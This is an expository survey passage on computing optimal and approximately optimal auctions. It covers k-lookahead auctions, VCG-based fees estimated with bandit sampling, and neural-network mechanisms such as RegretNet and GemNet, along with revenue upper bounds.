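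The best BIC revenue also bounds the best DSIC revenue from above and below. Yao's earlier *An n-to-1 Bidder Reduction for Multi-item Auctions and its Applications* (2014) proves that for additive bidders whose types are independent of one another, the best BIC revenue is at most nine times the best DSIC revenue. When the number of items is fixed, the interim program computes the best BIC revenue in polynomial time, and the best DSIC revenue must lie between a ninth of that amount and the full amount.

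The table gives neither a fast algorithm nor a proof of hardness when the number of possible values is fixed at three or more and the numbers of bidders and items can both grow.

The priors in the two-item proof are also far from typical. They put almost all the probability on values close to 1, spaced to encode the subset-sum problem, and a very small probability on one enormous value. A hard instance needs both many bidders and many possible values, since the two-item problem can be solved in polynomial time if either number is fixed.

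Researchers have found optimal mechanisms directly for some standard priors. Liu, Liu and Wang cite two such results for a single buyer. If the buyer's values are exponentially distributed, offering all the items as one bundle is optimal for any number of items. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, an explicit pricing scheme is optimal for up to six items.

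## Approximate mechanisms for many agents

With many agents and no special structure, a designer can rarely find a mechanism that is exactly optimal, exactly truthful and quick to compute. The hardness results for exact optima still leave room for methods that give up part of one of these goals. Three approaches give up different parts:

| Approach | Truthfulness | Objective | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
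| Solve a small program for the highest bidders | exact | at least a known fraction of the best revenue | polynomial if the number of bidders kept is fixed |
| Derive the form of the solution and estimate the rest | exact | highest welfare, but participation and budget conditions hold only on average | samples grow slightly faster than the number of agents |
| Train a neural network | approximate, or exact after a further check | no guarantee in advance | no guarantee |

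### Solving the program for the highest bidders only

Suppose 20 bidders with correlated values compete for one item. The explicit-prior program is small only if the prior lists few type profiles. In 2001 Amir Ronen proposed the lookahead auction, which sells only to the highest bidder. The seller works out how that bidder's value is distributed given the other 19 bids and offers the item at the price that maximizes expected revenue.

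The lookahead auction earns at least half of the optimal revenue. The optimal auction can't collect more from the highest bidder than the lookahead auction does, because the lookahead price maximizes revenue from that bidder. The optimal auction collects at most the second-highest value from everyone else, and the lookahead auction earns at least that much, since the highest bidder would always accept a price equal to the second-highest value.

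Dobzinski and colleagues extend the idea to the $k$-lookahead auction. The seller keeps the $k$ highest bidders, conditions the prior on the remaining bids, and solves the linear program for those $k$. With 20 bidders and ten possible values each, a table of the full prior has $10^{20}$ type profiles, but the program for the top three bidders has at most 1,000. The seller needs only a way to look up the probabilities of the top bidders' values given the other bids, rather than a list of the whole prior.

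Unlike the designer of a full mechanism, the seller can solve this program after seeing the bids, because it covers every report the top $k$ bidders could have made against the same excluded bids. A top bidder who reports less than the highest excluded value loses. An excluded bidder who bids high enough to enter the top $k$ displaces another bidder and must pay at least that bidder's value to win, which is no lower than their own. The auction is therefore DSIC and ex post IR.

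Dobzinski and colleagues prove that the optimal revenue is at most

$$\frac{3k-1}{2k-1}$$

times the revenue of the $k$-lookahead auction. This ratio is 5/3 for $k=2$ and falls towards 3/2 as $k$ grows. The proof compares the auction with three simpler ones. Let $v$ be the highest excluded value and let $t=(2k-1)/(k-1)$, which is 3 when $k=2$.

- **Cancelled sales.** Run the optimal auction for all the bidders, but cancel any sale to an excluded one.
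- **Fixed price.** Pick one of the top $k$ at random and offer the item to the others at $tv$. If nobody accepts, the picked bidder buys it for $v$.
- **Pivot.** Pick one of the top $k$ at random. If any of the others has a value above $tv$, run the best auction for the top $k$. Otherwise the picked bidder buys the item for $v$.

All three are truthful and sell only to the top $k$ agents, so the $k$-lookahead auction earns at least as much as each of them. Let $S$ be what the optimal auction earns from the top $k$ and $L$ what it earns from the rest. Running the optimal auction but cancelling any sale to the rest earns exactly $S$.

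The better of the other two mechanisms, the fixed price and the pivot auction, earns at least $L+S/t$. When no top bidder's value exceeds $tv$, selling at the fixed price $v$ recovers everything the excluded bidders would have paid and at least a fraction $1/t$ of what the top bidders would have paid. When some top bidder's value exceeds $tv$, the fixed price does well if the excluded bidders would have paid a large part of the revenue, and otherwise the pivot auction does. For $k=2$ and a total revenue of 1, the worst case is $S=0.6$ and $L=0.4$, where both bounds equal 0.6.

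The improved analysis that raised the guarantee for two bidders from 0.6 to about 0.622 covers every $k$. It gives the fraction $e^{1-1/k}/(e^{1-1/k}+1)$:

| Bidders kept | Profiles, with ten values each | Guaranteed fraction, 2010 | Improved fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.600 | 0.622 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.625 | 0.661 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.643 | 0.690 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.655 | 0.711 |
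| limit | – | 0.667 | 0.731 |

Each extra bidder multiplies the size of the program by ten, and the guarantee barely rises after the first few.

Dobzinski and colleagues suspected that the true fraction doesn't approach 1 either. Dobzinski and Uziely proved this in *Revenue Loss in Shrinking Markets* (2017), using a market in which one bidder always has the lowest value, slightly below 1. Bidder 1 may value the item much more, and everyone else's value is close to 1. Tiny differences among those other values encode the right price for bidder 1. A seller who uses these values to set that price can't also profit from selling to the bidders who hold them.

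The weakest bidder's value never changes, so it carries no information, and the seller can sell to this bidder whenever bidder 1 declines. Bidder 1 brings in about 1.58 on average and declines about 58% of the time, so selling to the weakest bidder in those cases raises the total to about 2.16. Leaving out the weakest bidder reduces revenue to 1.58, or 73% of that total. With 20 bidders, an auction that keeps the top 19 can therefore lose more than a quarter of the revenue, and 0.731 is the best possible guarantee for large $k$.

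The method doesn't carry over to buying. *Near-Optimal and Robust Mechanism Design for Covering Problems with Correlated Players* (2013) considers a buyer who must buy an item from one of several sellers. Excluding a single seller can make the expected payment arbitrarily many times the optimum, because the excluded seller's offer no longer limits what the winner receives.

### Deriving the form of the solution

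For some objectives, mathematical analysis can remove most of the unknowns before any computation. Osogami, Kinoshita and Wasserkrug (2024), in *Achieving PAC Guarantees in Mechanism Design through Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a mediator who runs a market in which each participant may turn out to be a buyer or a seller. The mediator wants the trades with the highest total value and does not seek a profit.

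The mechanisms use the payments of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Let $W(t)$ be the highest total value that any decision achieves when the types are $t$. Player $n$ pays a fee $h_n(t_{-n})$, which depends only on the others' types, and receives the total value that the others get from the decision. Its payoff is then $W(t)-h_n(t_{-n})$. The player can't change the fee, and a truthful report leads the mediator to the decision with the highest total value, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for any choice of fees.

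The linear program therefore only has to find the fees. With $N$ players, it makes the total expected fee as small as possible subject to

$$\mathbb E[W\mid t_n]-\mathbb E[h_n\mid t_n]\ge 0,\qquad \sum_n\mathbb E[h_n]\ge (N-1)\,\mathbb E[W].$$

The inequality on the left is ex interim IR, with one copy for each type of each player. The inequality on the right requires the fees to cover the mediator's payments on average.

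With $K$ types per player, the program has $NK^{N-1}$ unknown fees. For eight players with eight types each, that is 16.8 million unknowns but only 65 constraints. If types are independent, a player's own type gives no information about the others' types, so $\mathbb E[h_n\mid t_n]$ is the same for every $t_n$. Only the average of each player's fees then matters, so one constant fee per player is enough, which reduces the 16.8 million unknowns to eight.

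The highest constant fee that player $n$ would accept whatever its type is

$$F_n=\min_{t_n}\mathbb E[W\mid t_n].$$

Fees that satisfy all the constraints exist exactly when the sum of the $F_n$ is at least $(N-1)\,\mathbb E[W]$. The mediator can then lower the fees until its expected profit is zero. If types are correlated, this condition is still sufficient, but when it fails, fees that vary with the other agents' types may still work.

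Myerson's example with two traders shows how it can fail. The seller's value is 0 or 80, and the buyer's is 100 or 20. The gains from efficient trade are 100, 20, 20 and 0 in the four equally likely cases, or 35 on average. A strong trader (a seller with a value of 80 or a buyer with a value of 20) expects a gain of only 10, so neither trader's fee can exceed 10. The mediator collects 20, pays out 35 on average, and loses 15.

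Part of this loss comes from requiring VCG payments. If the mediator instead charges the buyer the lowest of the two possible values that would still lead to a trade, and pays the seller the highest of the two possible costs that would, the mechanism is still efficient and DSIC, and the average loss is only 5. Osogami and colleagues optimize only within the VCG family.

The fees satisfy only ex interim IR, like the entry fee in the first-price auction. A strong buyer who meets a strong seller pays 10 and gets nothing in return.

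### Estimating what remains

Computing $F_n$ exactly still requires finding the best decision for every type profile. Osogami and colleagues instead estimate $F_n$ by sampling. For a given type of player $n$, they draw the other players' types at random, find the best decision and record its total value. Averaging these values over repeated draws gives an estimate of $\mathbb E[W\mid t_n]$.

The task resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each type corresponds to a machine, and the designer wants to know the lowest average. The algorithm samples every type a few times, drops those whose averages are clearly too high to be the lowest, and uses the remaining samples on the rest.

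The number of samples needed to estimate the fees within an error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ grows in proportion to $(NK/\varepsilon^2)\log(N/\delta)$, while an exact calculation needs $K^N$ decisions. Osogami and colleagues tested the method on simulated markets with up to 128 players and eight types each, and the largest has about $4\times10^{115}$ type profiles. An earlier method that solved the linear program numerically had handled only two players with two types each.

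Errors in the estimates don't affect truthfulness or efficiency, because any constant fee preserves both, but they affect the participation and budget conditions. If the designer adds a safety margin, these conditions hold on average over types with high probability. The budget condition is more sensitive because the errors in all the fees add up. With eight players, aiming for an expected profit of 0.1 costs each player only 0.0125.

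The method works because the designer already knows which decision is best for each type profile. A seller who wants to maximize revenue doesn't know who should get the items, so fixing the payments in advance would not solve the problem. Each sample also requires finding an efficient decision. This is easy in the simulated market, where it only means matching the buyers with the highest values to the sellers with the lowest costs.

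### Regret, and mechanisms that are almost truthful

A neural network can represent a mechanism without a table by taking the bids as input and computing the allocation probabilities and payments. RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), uses one network for the allocation and another for the payments. It caps each payment at the bidder's expected value for what they get, so every bidder is willing to take part.

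Nothing in this design makes the auction truthful, so the training penalizes regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting. In the earlier notation, where $U_i(\hat v;v_i)$ is the utility of a bidder with true value $v_i$ when the reports are $\hat v$,

$$\text{regret}_i(v)=\max_{v_i'}\,U_i(v_i',v_{-i}\,;v_i)-U_i(v_i,v_{-i}\,;v_i).$$

A mechanism is DSIC if its regret is zero for every bidder and every list of values. If an auction charged the highest bidder their own bid, a bidder with value 2.5 facing a rival who bids 2 would have a regret of almost 0.5, because a bid just above 2 would also win.

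Training raises revenue on randomly drawn lists of values and increases the penalty on regret as long as any regret remains. As *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) explains, RegretNet also has to estimate the best lie. It starts from some false report and adjusts it step by step to raise the bidder's utility. If this search misses the best lie, the measured regret is too low.

Dütting and colleagues compared RegretNet with the linear program on two bidders and three items, with every value uniform between 0 and 1. RegretNet achieved revenue of 1.291 with an average regret below 0.001 after about nine hours of training. Even with a grid of only ten values per item, the linear program has a million type profiles, eight million unknowns and about two billion incentive constraints. Bidders whose values lie between grid points must also round them, and may then gain by lying or lose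 by taking part.

A small regret can still distort the comparison with truthful auctions. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) computes upper limits on the revenue of any DSIC auction. For two bidders and two items with uniform values, the limit is 0.892. RegretNet earns 0.908 with a regret of 0.001, so some of its revenue depends on bidders reporting truthfully when they could gain by lying. The gap of 0.016 isn't surprising, because the method described earlier for making an almost truthful auction exactly BIC loses revenue of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the square root of 0.001 is about 0.03.

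### Proving upper limits with a network

Jiang and colleagues find these limits with multipliers on the incentive constraints, as in the proof that the painting mechanism is optimal. Payments have no upper limit of their own, so the weighted sum of the constraints gives a finite bound only if all the payment terms cancel exactly. A network that output the multipliers directly would almost never meet this condition.

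Their network instead outputs, for each type, the proportions of a flow of probability that go to each other type or leave the system. Solving a set of linear equations turns these proportions into multipliers for which the payments cancel. The resulting upper bound is therefore valid even if the network is poorly trained, though it may be higher than necessary. For uniformly distributed values, a correction for rounding extends the bound to continuous values.

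Finer grids give tighter bounds. For two bidders and two items, the bound falls from 0.944 with ten values per item to 0.892 with 50. Jiang and colleagues could solve the linear program itself only up to ten values per item. At 12 values it has about 36 million coefficients, far fewer than in the routing problems that GPU solvers have handled, so another solver might go beyond ten values. At 50 values it would have about 190 billion coefficients, more than four times the 2026 record.

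### Networks that are exactly truthful

Every DSIC auction offers each bidder a menu that depends only on the other bidders' bids. *GemNet* (2024), by Wang, Jiang and Parkes, builds this property into a network that takes the rivals' bids as input and outputs a menu of allocations and prices. The bidder gets the entry with the highest utility. Lying can't change the bidder's own menu, so it can't get them a better entry.

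Two bidders' favourite entries may still include the same item. Training makes this rare, and a mixed-integer program then adjusts the prices so that it can't happen for any values. The program checks a grid of values and leaves a margin wide enough to cover the values in between. Each bidder's adjusted prices still don't depend on that bidder's own report, so the auction stays truthful.

GemNet's revenue is a lower limit on the optimum, and Jiang and colleagues' bound is an upper limit:

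| Uniform values | GemNet | Upper limit | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.876 | 0.892 | 1.8% |
| 3 bidders, 2 items | 1.079 | 1.120 | 3.7% |

For three bidders, RegretNet's 1.111 lies between the two limits, so the bound doesn't settle whether a truthful auction could earn that much.

The grid limits GemNet to small problems. *BundleFlow* (2025) handles a single bidder whose value for a bundle may differ from the sum of its items' values. The number of bundles doubles with each added item. Each menu entry is a lottery over a limited list of bundles, so the program can compute the bidder's utility exactly. Extending this to several bidders would require GemNet's grid, and *BundleFlow* leaves reducing the grid's computation to future work.

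### More bidders for one item

Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, study the single-item auction with correlated bidders, where finding the best deterministic auction is NP-hard for three or more bidders. They start from a greedy rule that isn't truthful. For each list of bids, it gives the item to the bidder for whom extending sales down to their value adds the most revenue. This gain is the weight used in the two-bidder graph. The greedy rule's revenue is always an upper limit on the revenue of the best truthful auction. In the earlier three-entry example, the greedy rule earns 6.7 and the best truthful auction earns 6.5.

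A network with two layers of 20 nodes then learns to imitate the greedy rule. It is too small to copy the rule's fine detail, where most of the violations occur. A mixed-integer program searches the trained network for any case where a winner would lose by bidding more. If it finds none, the auction is exactly truthful.

Guo and colleagues add any such cases they find to the training or repair the auction while it runs. Suppose the network sells to a bidder at bids from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.62 upwards, but not in between. The repair sets the price at 0.62, so a bid of 0.55 no longer wins. A last step raises any price that is too low for the prior. For example, it raises a price of 0.4 to 0.5 for a bidder whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. Raising prices can't cause the seller to promise the item twice.

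On randomly generated priors, and for two bidders also on seven priors built from magic squares, the average shortfall from the greedy limit was:

| Bidders | Guo and colleagues | RegretNet, made truthful | Second-price auction with the best minimum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

With five bidders, RegretNet earns less than the second-price auction once it has to be truthful.

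Guo and colleagues' three-bidder auctions earn more than 99% of the greedy limit. This is consistent with the hardness result that caps the guarantees of fast algorithms at about 98.4%, because the cap applies to the worst possible prior and the test priors were mostly random. When Guo and colleagues used an optimizer to search for difficult priors, the basic method failed on two of them. A hundred training runs on each produced truthful auctions, but none had nearly optimal revenue. Adding the counterexamples and the repair step brought the revenue close to the limit again.

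The exact mixed-integer program for the best deterministic auction, with bids rounded to multiples of 0.01, took seconds for two bidders but didn't scale to three. With five bidders, there would be $10^{10}$ possible lists of bids. The network for five bidders, by contrast, has fewer than 700 parameters, but the check for truthfulness works only because the network is so small.
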